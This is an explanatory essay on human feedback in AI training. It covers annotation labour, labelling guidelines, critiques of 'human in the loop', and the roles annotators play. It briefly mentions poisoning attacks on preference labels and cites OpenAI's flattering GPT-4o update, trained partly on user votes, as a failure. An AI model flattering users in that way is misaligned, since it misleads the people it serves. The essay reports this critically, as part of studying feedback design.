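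These results come from simulations, so they do not show how often doctors' trust in a model corrupts real records. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) examines a model that had been in clinical use and suggests that removing outcomes the model may have influenced could help. Correct predictions can also distort the data. If doctors act on a warning and save the patient, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes research that found that acting on predictions often made later models worse.

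### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its choice without telling the requester. Someone under time pressure may be tempted to do this, and may honestly believe that the chatbot's judgment is better than their own. The requester pays for a human label but receives an AI label that looks like one. If the chatbot makes the same errors as the model in training and the annotator corrects none of them, all 100 errors in the earlier example become labels.

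Using a different chatbot may not help much. In the New York experiment, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 score of 0.62, but the two models matched the unaided annotators with scores of only 0.44 and 0.47. Two annotators who secretly consulted different chatbots might therefore agree with each other unusually often, and a requester who treats agreement as a sign of quality would rate both highly. A preference label is also just a click, so it has no wording that could reveal its source.

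### Does assistance save time and improve consistency?

Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators who saw a model's suggestions took longer than those who did not, although the usual argument for suggestions is that they make annotators faster and labels more consistent. The difference may be due to an extra question these annotators had to answer about how good the suggestions were. The researchers describe other evidence on productivity as mixed. Annotators in this task had to read the whole excerpt with or without suggestions. Suggestions would presumably save more time when most of the work is producing the label, as when tracing the outline of a tumour on a scan.

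The evidence for greater consistency is stronger. The five annotators unanimously applied only 8 percent of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, but 38 percent when the form highlighted them in advance. The suggestions did not seem to make people careless, since those who saw them failed simple comprehension questions about as often as those who did not. However, showing five people the same suggestion tends to make them agree whether it is right or wrong. This agreement is useful when it removes careless differences, but harmful when people had real reasons to disagree.

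Showing labellers the model's suggestions is easiest to justify where the requester can check the answers independently. If later scans reveal which patients had a tumour, a hospital can test whether doctors who see the model's suggestion are right more often than doctors who do not. Where no such check exists, the requester can at least measure how strongly the model influences people. Adam and colleagues suggest recording doctors' opinions before and after they see a prediction, and leaving cases with unreliable predictions out of the next update. They would record both opinions only for a small random sample of patients, because asking twice about every patient would disrupt the doctors' work.

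## Who decides what labellers may say?

Even when labellers see no suggestions from a model, the requester has already chosen the categories, written the instructions and decided which answers count as mistakes. Critics therefore object that the feedback in the loop is attributed to the labellers but reflects the requester's judgment.

Researchers had mostly blamed biased labels on annotators' personal views, as Miceli, Schuessler and Yang pointed out in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020). But if the requester had largely settled the answers beforehand, as this objection holds, hiring different annotators would do little to reduce bias. Users of the finished model cannot see how the labels were decided. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) argues that a chatbot's text seems to have no author, which makes its choices look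 neutral.

### Two studies of annotation work

Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks at two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. Both hired people with few other options. The workers in Buenos Aires were young people from poor neighbourhoods, and those in Sofia were refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The 24 interviews also covered managers at larger annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images. The researchers interpreted their findings using the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that people accept as natural.

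In a later, larger study, *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada examined an outsourcing firm in Argentina and three online platforms on which Venezuelans did small paid tasks. They collected 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews, with 41 workers, six managers and eight people who commissioned labels. They also signed up on the platforms and did some of the tasks. "Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for an arrangement of texts, practices and objects through which power works, so they studied the workers' software and scores as well as the instructions.

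The two studies are not independent. The Argentine firm is evidently the same one, and some of the same quotations appear in both.

### The categories on offer

The requester's most basic control is the list of possible labels. On one Venezuelan platform, workers had to give each photographed face one racial label: White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, or Ambiguous. They could choose "Ambiguous" only if they could not identify the race. The list came from a US company, and Miceli and Posada report that it made no sense to many of the Latin American workers.

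A similar project in Sofia gave labellers the categories Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. About 98 percent of the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, but the list had no category for people from that region, unless they counted as Caucasian.

In a task about street scenes, the requester wrote a rule for pedestrians sitting on the ground or on a bench but none for those lying down. An update later added a label for them. Miceli and Posada infer that the requester had overlooked people who sleep in the street. A driverless car trained on the original labels might have had trouble recognising them, though nobody tested this.

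Workers on the three platforms had to choose from a fixed menu of labels and could not add or suggest a missing one. The Argentine firm once let its staff invent the categories, in a trial project for a potential client. They had to count the vehicles entering a petrol station and decide which kinds to distinguish. Even without a list, they were looking for the client's answer, as their quality analyst explained: "We try to guess what the client would value the most."

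### The written instructions

Requesters use instructions to decide the cases that a list of labels leaves open. Several hate speech tasks used a definition based on the groups that US law protects. One worker, Gonzalo, explained that the requester would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. In another task, the requester told workers not to label a plainly antisemitic image as racist.

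Commercial aims affect definitions too. A social media company had workers mark posts that were "building awareness", meaning awareness of a brand or product. Posts mainly about the author's own life did not qualify. Another requester told workers to consider only the dominant meaning of an ambiguous search term unless they had a compelling reason not to, though the dominant meaning may differ between the United States and Venezuela.

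Training reinforced the instructions. One platform put new workers through a week of unpaid online classes, which it called a boot camp. A worker named Cecilia recalled being advised "to think like a machine and not like a human". Requesters took a similar view of quality. An engineer at a German company told the researchers that noise in the data "is what doesn't fit your guidelines", a definition that covers thoughtful objections as well as careless mistakes.

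### Gold labels and agreement scores

The platforms enforced the instructions by scoring workers automatically. Miceli and Posada describe three checks. The platform showed a worker the same item again later and treated a changed answer as spam. It compared some answers with gold labels, which the requester had fixed in advance. It also compared workers with each other and took the most common answer to be correct. (The evidence for this last check comes from interviews and from earlier observations of another platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk.)

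Gold labels catch people who click at random, but on questions of opinion they also catch people who disagree with the requester. Suppose a requester hides 20 gold items among 200 posts, and the answers to five of them depend on whether hostility to migrants counts as hateful. An annotator who disagrees with the requester only about those five scores 75 percent. If the platform bans everyone below 80 percent, she has to give answers she believes are wrong to keep the work.

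Agreement scores reward people for guessing what others will answer. Venezuelan workers wrote guides for each other, and many of their online groups used these to keep members' answers close to the majority's. This differs from strategic labelling because the workers wanted to be paid, not to influence the model. A strategyproof training method would not have changed that. Their agreement is weaker evidence of quality, as it is when annotators all see the same suggestion from a model. Requesters still have reasons to measure agreement, including protection against careless or hostile labels.

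### Pay, bans and nowhere to object

The scores mattered because workers could lose their income over them. One instruction document included the words "We value your individual opinion" and ended with a warning that those who gave low-quality answers "will be banned and not paid".

The Venezuelan workers earned about 20 dollars a week on average, and they put the national minimum wage at about one dollar a month. Olivia, who had diabetes, paid for her insulin with this income. The platforms set minimum payouts of between 5 and 12 dollars, so anyone banned before reaching the minimum lost the money. A worker called Juan lost his account despite a high accuracy score. He never learned why, and he believed asking about it on the platform's chat channel would get a person banned.

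Objections rarely reached the requester. At the Argentine firm, an annotator took a question to a reviewer, who could pass it to a team leader, then to the quality department and finally to the client. Elisabeth, a reviewer, confirmed that the client had the final say. In an earlier project she had been entirely sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded, "I had been wrong all along".

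There were exceptions. The Argentine firm's largest client drafted its instructions with the firm's managers and team leaders. One of the three platforms let workers comment on the outputs they were judging, which Miceli and Posada recommend as a model for others.

### What interviews and documents can show

This kind of evidence can show what requesters asked for, how platforms enforced it and how workers explain their own compliance. The documents are especially useful because they do not depend on anyone's memory. But neither study counted how often workers gave a label they disagreed with. The researchers also did not train a model on the labels, so the studies do not measure how much this control changed a model's behaviour.

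Miceli and Posada found platform workers through online groups and then through those workers' contacts, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. The fieldwork ended in 2021, before ChatGPT, and many of the tasks involved labelling images or moderating content. But one task came close to preference labelling, as workers had to pick the better of two lists of search suggestions.

Agreement is also hard to interpret. Most annotators in the earlier study found the labels self-evident. When a researcher asked how anyone could tell from a photograph that a person was over 65, the project manager Ali zoomed in on the area around the eyes and answered, "Everything is clear!" Miceli and colleagues read such answers as a sign that workers had come to see the client's categories as natural. That may be so, but if agreement counts as evidence of imposition as well as protest, it is hard to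 see what would count against it. Annotators sometimes agree with a label because it is accurate, as with a visible scratch on a car door. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare labels given with and without the instructions.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups and had every group judge whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful.

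| Group of 20 annotators | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Given a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Given the definition and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. If all 200 posts had split a group in the same way, 73.9 percent agreement would correspond to roughly 17 votes against 3, and 93.7 percent to between 19 against 1 and a unanimous vote. The detailed guidelines removed most of the visible disagreement, while the short definition removed none. The results show how much instructions can change labels, but not how many annotators in the third group privately disagreed with the labels they submitted.

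Röttger and colleagues did not train a model on these labels either, but the idealised formula for RLHF suggests what the effect could be. Suppose 100 labellers would split 70 to 30 between answers A and B on their own judgment, and 95 to 5 under detailed instructions. With β at 0.5, training would multiply the odds of A by 5.4 without the instructions and by 361 with them. The attackers in the poisoning experiments mostly controlled 10 percent of the labels or less, whereas a sentence in the instructions reaches every annotator, and the requester does not have to evade any checks.

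### Who labels for language models now?

Developers of language models say little about the labellers they employ. Lodoen and Orchard collected figures from other papers, mostly about early projects. About half of OpenAI's labellers came from the Philippines and Bangladesh, while Anthropic's were largely white. For one early model, OpenAI selected labellers who agreed with each other, and they agreed 76 percent of the time. Anthropic selected for writing skill and saw less agreement. Developers can therefore reduce disagreement through their choice of labellers, before giving them any instructions.

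*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that technology companies often recruit feedback workers from the Global South. To imitate this, the researchers recruited 400 people for their experiment, 90 percent of them from Africa. *InterMT* (2025), a Chinese research project on preferences about text and images, employed 30 full-time annotators who had already worked on leading commercial language models. It published their pay and hours, which few companies do.

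Developers have also begun to pay professionals for their judgment. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that financial analyses and advertisements can't be tested automatically as code can, so AI companies pay professionals to write detailed standards for good work in their field. Mercor, which recruits such professionals, says that about 30,000 work on its platform each week. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported the rates recruiters were advertising.

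| Workers | Pay | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators at the Argentine firm, 2019 | $1.70 an hour | Salary, equal to the legal minimum wage |
| Preference annotators in Beijing, 2025 (*InterMT*) | $8.56 to $10.23 an hour | Estimated average; the local minimum was $3.66 |
| Participants from Africa and Southeast Asia, 2025 (*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*) | $15 an hour | Average payment in an academic experiment |
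| Copywriters (凤凰网) | From $45 an hour | Rate in a job advertisement |
| Attorneys, 2026 (PYMNTS) | $400 an hour | Rate in job advertisements |

An advertised hourly rate is a poor guide to what people earn in a month. 凤凰网 describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her content marketing job to AI. Mercor required her to install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who wrote sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and criteria for a good answer. The managers called the customer only "the client" and did not explain the project's purpose. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that it was over.

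Katya had more influence over the content of her labels than the Venezuelan workers had over theirs, because her expertise let her write the criteria for a good answer rather than choose from options someone else had set. But other workers reviewed what she wrote, and the client could decide what to do with it without telling her. She also had no say in what the model was for.

bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports a similar experience from a communications specialist who could not give her name because of confidentiality clauses in her contract. Soon after she began work for a leading AI laboratory, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that took longer. This is one anonymous worker's account, but shorter deadlines could plausibly affect the labels too. In the earlier fieldwork, Miceli and colleagues found that annotators under time pressure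 relied more heavily on clear guidelines.

### Lawsuits and organising

Some of these disputes have reached the courts. In May 2025, annotators brought a proposed class action against Surge AI, whose clients include Meta and OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025), they allege that the company wrongly treated them as independent contractors and so denied them protections such as a minimum wage and overtime pay. Morse (2026), in *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*, reports a similar case on behalf of thousands of college students and others over a recruiting company's alleged control of their assignments, pay and working methods.

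Scale AI, another large supplier of labels, agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it misclassified workers, while denying liability. This comes from *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a blog post by King & Siegel, a law firm with an interest in finding more clients with such claims. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor faced at least seven class actions in April 2026 after a data breach. The plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

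These cases concern employment and privacy, not which answers labellers may give, and the allegations remain unproven. But control over the work is central to the employment claims. King & Siegel argue that companies risk liability in California if they closely control how labellers work while calling them contractors. A requester who wants uniform labels may therefore have to either employ the labellers or give them more freedom as contractors.

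Annotators have also organised outside the courts. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, collects complaints from US data workers about low pay, unpaid training and unclear evaluation, though it also acknowledges that workers value the flexibility. Workers at the Argentine firm had successfully pressed for permanent jobs with a fixed salary, and the Venezuelans warned each other about faulty tasks that would mark correct answers as wrong. Most of these demands were about pay and conditions, but better conditions could also affect the labels, because an annotator who can afford to lose a task is freer to question it.

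### Why developers want this control

Control over labels can be reasonably defended. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive from prescriptive instructions. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own view, which a researcher needs in order to study how opinions on hate speech differ. A company that has to enforce one content policy consistently needs prescriptive instructions, which ask annotators to apply a single belief set out in the guidelines.

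Prescriptive instructions also make errors easier to find. If annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the requester can fix either problem. When a requester has asked for personal opinions, disagreement might be a mistake or a difference of view. Röttger and colleagues think the worst choice is to leave annotators unsure which kind of answer the requester wants. The document that described workers' individual opinions as valuable but also threatened to ban workers seems to be an example.

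Labels collected without guidelines would also be biased. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Targeted prompts reduced this bias but did not eliminate it. A requester's instructions can therefore protect people whom annotators would otherwise treat unfairly. Collecting annotators' own opinions properly is also expensive. One project that Röttger and colleagues mention gathered judgments from 641 annotators but could cover only 15 examples.

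Developers are answerable for their products, and a label can have serious consequences. Cecilia's trainers advised her to think like a machine, explaining that if she labelled a police car as an ordinary car, a driverless car might learn the mistake and cause a crash. Votes from users who follow no instructions also cause problems, as OpenAI found with its flattering update. Annotators may also welcome guidance. Several annotators interviewed by Miceli and colleagues found their work easier with clear instructions and fewer categories.

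These are good reasons for a requester to write detailed instructions and check whether people follow them, but they do not justify dismissing people for asking questions. The requester who forgot about pedestrians lying down needed consistent labels and someone to point out the gap in the instructions. A worker who followed the instructions and reported the problem would have met both needs.

### Visible to whom?

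Röttger and colleagues also argue that prescriptive guidelines aid accountability. The guidelines state the belief that annotators must apply, so people can read and challenge it. This is an advantage over a dataset in which nobody knows what the annotators had in mind. Röttger and colleagues published their own guidelines, so anyone can check what their annotators had to do.

Companies often keep their labelling guidelines secret. Röttger and colleagues give social media moderation as their main example of a task that needs prescriptive labels, but they note that it took a whistleblower to reveal the 300-page guidelines for Facebook's moderators. In a project on damaged cars in Sofia, the client would not let Miceli and colleagues publish the labels because it considered them a strategic advantage. An annotator at Mercor who does not know whose model she is training cannot tell the public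 what that developer asked for. In such cases, the requester and, to some extent, the annotators can see the belief that the labels encode, but the people who will use the model cannot.

Some developers, such as OpenAI, publish general principles for how their models should behave. These principles are useful, but they don't show how annotators had to apply them in difficult cases or which answers led to a ban. Requesters need to keep test items secret, because gold labels stop working once annotators know which items are tests, but they can still publish the rules behind those items. Protecting a commercial advantage is a more serious obstacle to publishing the rules, and it conflicts with the claim that written guidelines make a company accountable.

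Miceli and colleagues propose that requesters document the rules and also record whose product the labels serve, who devised the categories and who resolved disagreements. This record would show how much influence annotators had, though it would not give them more.

### Letting annotators change the categories

In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) tried to share this control. They wanted a dataset of news articles about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender, labelled for harmful and responsible reporting. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries took part. The organisers drafted categories from existing reporting guidelines and invited the participants to change them.

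Participants in the first workshop, held in English, Spanish and Portuguese, changed the labelling task considerably. They pointed out that photographs can frame a crime as much as words do, so the organisers added images. Participants also proposed a category for passive phrasing that hides the killer's responsibility, which is common in Spanish-language reports. One of the translations was itself harmful. The organisers' example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", had been translated into Spanish as "crimen pasional", a phrase long used to excuse such murders.

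The participants could not agree on one list for the whole world, differing, for example, on whether a report should give the exact location of a crime. The organisers gave up the single list and held separate workshops in Spanish, with 31 participants, and English, with 14. The Spanish-speaking group, mostly from Latin America, agreed on a working list. Gao and colleagues call this a "tactical consensus", meaning an agreement good enough for one purpose in one setting. The English-speaking group, whose members came from countries as different as Nepal and Kenya, found it much harder to agree.

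This shows that annotators can improve categories when allowed to, and that some disagreements remain even after long, friendly discussion. Conditions were unusually favourable, because the organisers recruited largely through an existing network and the participants shared feminist commitments. A developer who brought together people with opposed views could expect less agreement.

The scale was also tiny by industry standards. After the workshops, 28 people labelled an average of 15.5 articles each on their own, or about 430 in total if an article is counted once for each person who labelled it. Bai and colleagues had about 160,000 comparisons for their assistant. The workshops might still help a large project if a small group designed the categories and many others applied them, but the larger group would again be following someone else's instructions. Gao and colleagues describe no model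 trained on the labels, so their study provides no evidence on whether shared control produces a better model. They deliberately left open whether AI should have any role in this kind of reporting.

The organisers also made some decisions without the participants, including how much to pay them. The first workshop was unpaid. Participants in the later ones received 60 dollars, or 100 if they led a discussion, and those who labelled articles afterwards received 40 dollars, plus up to 150 more if they labelled more articles. Gao and colleagues considered asking the participants how to divide this money but decided against it, partly because budgets and payment systems left little room to act on the answers.

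## Is "human in the loop" too simple a description?

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for a worker who sorts photographed faces into racial categories, a doctor who can overrule a prediction, and a chatbot user who presses thumbs-down. The worker may influence the next version of a model but makes no decisions about the people in the photographs. The doctor decides what happens to one patient and may never influence the model. The user doesn't know whether the rating has any effect. Critics object that using one phrase for all these arrangements leaves it unclear what the loop is and what the human is supposed to contribute.

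### Where the loop comes from

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from control engineering. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an early diagram by Sheridan and colleagues of a machine that a person supervises from a distance. Sensors might measure the position of a robot arm. A controller compares this with the intended position and drives the motors, which move the arm and so change the next reading. The signal returns to where it started, so the path is a loop. A person who watches the readings and can send new instructions is in that loop, and sees the effect of each instruction in time to correct the next one.

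In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping them informed without expecting them to act. Wilson and colleagues think people now confuse this meaning with the one that implies control, so someone who merely receives information sounds like someone who can influence the outcome.

They argue that deployed decision systems have no return path, so the person involved is at one point on a line rather than in a loop. Suppose a bank's system recommends refusing a loan and a clerk approves the refusal. The information came from the applicant, a credit agency and the bank's own records, but the decision does not normally go back to each of these sources for correction. The clerk never learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

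Many systems have no feedback path to the model, but some have one that nobody designed. In a hospital simulated by Adam and colleagues, a wrong prediction of death could return to the model as a training label. This is a loop in the engineering sense, but it takes months, the doctor cannot see it, and it made the model worse. A feedback path lets people correct errors only if someone notices them before they return to the model.

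Wilson and colleagues accept that learning loops are real loops, but point out they "are not designed to provide oversight". A thumbs-down does not withdraw a chatbot's answer, which the user has already read. Any benefit comes with the next version of the model and goes mostly to other people.

They also claim that interactive machine learning systems, in which a person repeatedly corrects a model to improve its decisions, are far from being deployed in settings with serious consequences. This claim is too strong if applied to learning loops in general, because OpenAI trained its flattering GPT-4o update partly on users' votes and released it to the public.

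### What a moderator's click does

Suppose a social media platform's classifier flags a post as hateful, and a moderator reviews it and clicks "remove". The effect of that click depends on how the platform has set up its system.

| Arrangement | Decision review? | Training label? |
|---|---|---|
| The post stays up until the moderator decides, and the platform does not train on the verdict | Yes | No |
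| The classifier has already removed the post for good, and the verdict goes into the next training set | No | Yes |
| The post stays up until the moderator decides, and the verdict goes into the next training set | Yes | Yes |
| The classifier has already removed the post for good, and the platform only records that a person looked at it | No | No |

The moderator might see the same screen in all four cases, and the platform's owner could claim each time to have a human in the loop. But the consequences of a wrong click are very different. In the first arrangement, one author loses one post. In the second, the click doesn't affect that post, but it may make the next version of the model more likely to penalise similar ones.

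A good decision can be a bad label. Suppose the moderator removes an ordinary holiday photograph because someone in it is hiding from a violent former partner. The decision is right, but a model trained on only the photograph and the decision learns that holiday photographs break the rules. A platform that wants to use moderators' clicks as both decisions and labels would have to ask moderators for their reasons, or at least leave such cases out of the training data.

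### Who is in control?

In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) sort systems by who makes the decision. In their first example, people can correct a video recommendation system's choices or feed it misleading information, but the system decides what to show after taking this into account. In their second example, a doctor prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee, and an AI system suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. The doctor makes the final decision, and she may keep the prescription because relieving the acute pain matters more, or change it because she had not known about the diabetes.

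Natarajan and colleagues reserve "human in the loop" for systems where the AI is in control, such as a language model whose text gets thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. When a person is in control, such as a doctor who uses an AI, they call the system "AI in the loop". One difference is that the doctor's work would exist without the AI.

The distinction affects what a developer should test. For the video system, measures such as accuracy are a reasonable start, and the main danger from people is bad or hostile feedback, so the system needs a way to judge its labellers' credibility. Accuracy is not enough for the doctor's assistant, because the doctor might ignore good advice, follow bad advice or misread it. A hospital therefore needs to test whether patients do better when doctors have the tool. The doctor also needs to understand the advice well enough to decide whether to trust it.

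Natarajan and colleagues apply this to tasks in six fields. They would have software grade assignments but leave curriculum changes to teachers, and have it detect early Alzheimer's disease but leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. An automated task is often part of a larger one that a person controls, as when software checks for drug interactions while a doctor makes the diagnosis.

Their terminology is awkward because it uses "human in the loop" to mean that the human is *not* in control, probably the opposite of what most people take it to mean. Wilson and colleagues find the distinction useful, but they object to a similar proposal to speak of "computers in the loop" because it still implies that decisions travel in a loop.

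The name of a task also doesn't show who controls it. Natarajan and colleagues list fraud detection as automated, with the AI flagging transactions and people confirming. The analyst decides if the bank waits for confirmation of the fraud before blocking a card, but the system has already decided if the bank blocks the card at once and the analyst looks at the case the next morning.

In a learning loop, the organisation that requests the labels has more control than either the labeller or the model. It chooses which labels to use, what to train for and whether to release the result. For example, OpenAI decided to launch the flattering update and later to withdraw it, and neither the users who voted nor the model could make either decision.

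### How a human overseer can make a bad system acceptable

Having a person check a system can do harm if it persuades others to accept a system they should have rejected. Green (2021) argues this about human review of government decisions in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them assumed that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green finds that the vast majority of the evidence contradicts this.

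Some evidence shows people deferring too much to algorithms, following wrong advice or missing a problem because the system did not raise an alert. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Other evidence shows people overruling algorithms in harmful ways. US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also reports an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff managed to override many of their risk tool's errors.

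If oversight usually fails, requiring it mainly gives an agency a reason to adopt a flawed tool and a junior employee to blame when the tool goes wrong. Allegheny County's officials wrote that their tool would have few if any unintended adverse effects, because staff were willing to use their own discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted the use of risk scores in sentencing because judges kept discretion over how to use them. Rules against "solely" automated decisions are even easier to satisfy, because an agency can add someone who approves everything.

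The court cases are good evidence that people use human discretion to justify these tools, but weaker evidence that the courts would have banned the tools without this argument. Poor oversight can also be better than none. Green acknowledges that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, even though they tend to override it at the wrong times.

The same caution applies to a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Wilson and colleagues cite. Across more than a hundred studies, people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. A doctor using a model could do worse than the model alone but still better than the doctor alone. The review found losses mainly in decision tasks and where the AI was better than the human, so adding a human reviewer to a very accurate system could make the results less accurate. An agency might still want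 a reviewer who can consider circumstances the system was not built to handle.

Green defines human oversight as judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, so his argument does not automatically apply to learning loops. But a chatbot company could gain unearned trust in a similar way by mentioning its thousands of annotators, even though none of them sees an answer before the user does. Green wants government agencies to justify the algorithm itself in public before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, rather than simply remove the human and let the algorithm decide.

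### Is the phrase harmless shorthand?

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system look good by mentioning a human without disclosing the system's drawbacks. One could reply that "human in the loop" is just shorthand. Researchers have used it for years for active learning and other kinds of labelling, and the term misleads nobody if the paper goes on to describe its procedure. Many technical terms are poor metaphors, and replacing this one would not make any moderator more careful.

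The reply works as long as the details follow, but many people see the phrase "human in the loop" without them. Two executives at the firm Marsh McLennan, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, note that it sometimes refers to training a model and sometimes to using it. They want organisations to specify which part of the system needs a human, what that person should achieve and what expertise this requires. A chatbot that helps customers find forms may need only periodic checks, while one that approves refunds may need an experienced employee with the authority to intervene. They warn that without such details, the human may provide only a false sense of security.

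Their own article shows how easy it is to confuse the meanings. It describes human oversight of training as a way to ensure that a system does no harm, but does not distinguish people who supervise the training from people who supply labels for it. The distinction matters because an annotator who compares two answers has no power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

The phrase "human in the loop" plausibly misleads the public, but this is unproven, since none of these critics measured how people understand it. Wilson and colleagues propose surveys and fieldwork with the people who are supposed to check AI decisions, which would show how those people see their role but not what customers believe. An experiment could test the phrase's effect by giving two groups the same description of a system, adding the phrase for only one group, and asking both what a human could prevent.

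Wilson and colleagues recommend that readers ask whether the human is involved in training or in decisions and, if in decisions, what effect the human has and what the evidence for it is. A platform could answer that moderators see every flagged post before it is removed and reject 8 percent of the flags. Users would learn far more from that answer than from "human in the loop", and they could check later whether the figure had changed.

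### What is an annotator's judgment for?

Even when a click is clearly a training label, it may be unclear why the annotator's judgment should count. Coyne distinguishes three roles.

In the first, annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. If the designers disagree with a label, they have no reason to keep it. In the second, annotators provide evidence, either about a fact, such as whether a claim is true, or about a community's views, such as what most people find offensive. Designers who ignore such evidence may be making a mistake. In the third, annotators have authority as representatives of the public. The developer has a reason to act on their verdict because of who they are, even if nobody can show that it is correct. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. A single annotator has no such authority. The group must be a random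 or representative selection of the population, and the developer must normally agree to accept its decisions.

Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold labels from the designers, or agreement between annotators | A majority label is usually enough |
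| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between annotators | A majority label may be enough |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the proportions |
| Authority as representatives | A random, representative sample | Should the system be unable to say this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

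Developers don't always keep the roles separate. In a 2022 paper on an early model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", which is the first role. They also preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time. But in some instructions they only told annotators to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, so an annotator could not tell whether to apply the company's idea of harm, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests such instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

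Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classes as evidence. The researchers also discussed hard cases with the annotators in a chat channel, which mixed the two groups' views to some extent. Coyne's main example of authority is jury learning, a research method that predicts how each annotator would label something. This is a rather limited kind of authority, because a practitioner chooses whose predicted verdicts count.

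The first and third roles are incompatible. If a requester recruits a representative sample and then drops the people who fail its gold labels, the sample is no longer representative, though it may still look that way from outside. Coyne warns that a company could advertise its model as the product of expert or public judgment while keeping the final say, and so appear to share responsibility for harm when most of that responsibility is still its own. This resembles humanwashing, except that the company misrepresents whose judgment the model reflects rather than what a person can stop.

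One might doubt that annotators can have real authority, since the developer recruits them and writes the questions. Coyne replies that an organisation can create a body with power over it, as governments do with independent agencies. This is possible in principle, but the law often protects an agency's independence, whereas a developer who dislikes a panel's verdicts can usually stop hiring the panel. Coyne acknowledges that developers seldom explicitly consent to be bound.

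Coyne does not think that authority is always the right choice either. A company may reasonably decide for itself whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, and the first role has the advantage of leaving responsibility clearly with the developer. He recommends evidence about facts for a medication dose, evidence about community views for offensive words in song lyrics, and authority for politically controversial answers. He would collect labels separately for each kind of question. The developer would then have to decide how much weight to give each set of labels, and Coyne concedes that this decision raises the same problem.

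### Seventy against thirty

Suppose 100 annotators judge whether a chatbot may tell a particular joke about a religion, and 70 say yes and 30 say no. How the requester should respond depends on the annotators' role.

If the labellers are extending the designers' judgment, their split over the joke is noise. If the designers would allow the joke, the thirty labellers who rejected it have misapplied the policy, and the requester can explain it again. The seventy who accepted it are wrong if the designers would forbid it, even though they are the majority.

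If the annotators are providing evidence about the community's views, the finding is that about 30 percent of people object to the joke. A single majority label of "acceptable" would hide this.

If the thirty have authority, they have lost a vote, and that may settle the matter, as in other votes. But if 25 of them belong to the religion in question, the requester has to consider whether a fair procedure would give them more weight. It should do so before the vote, because afterwards it could choose a rule that produced whatever result it liked.

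The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, gives some reason to trust a majority on questions of fact, such as whether a stated dose of a drug is safe. If 101 annotators judge independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each is right only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because many share a misconception, the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time. A large minority is therefore a reason to check whether its members know something the others do not.

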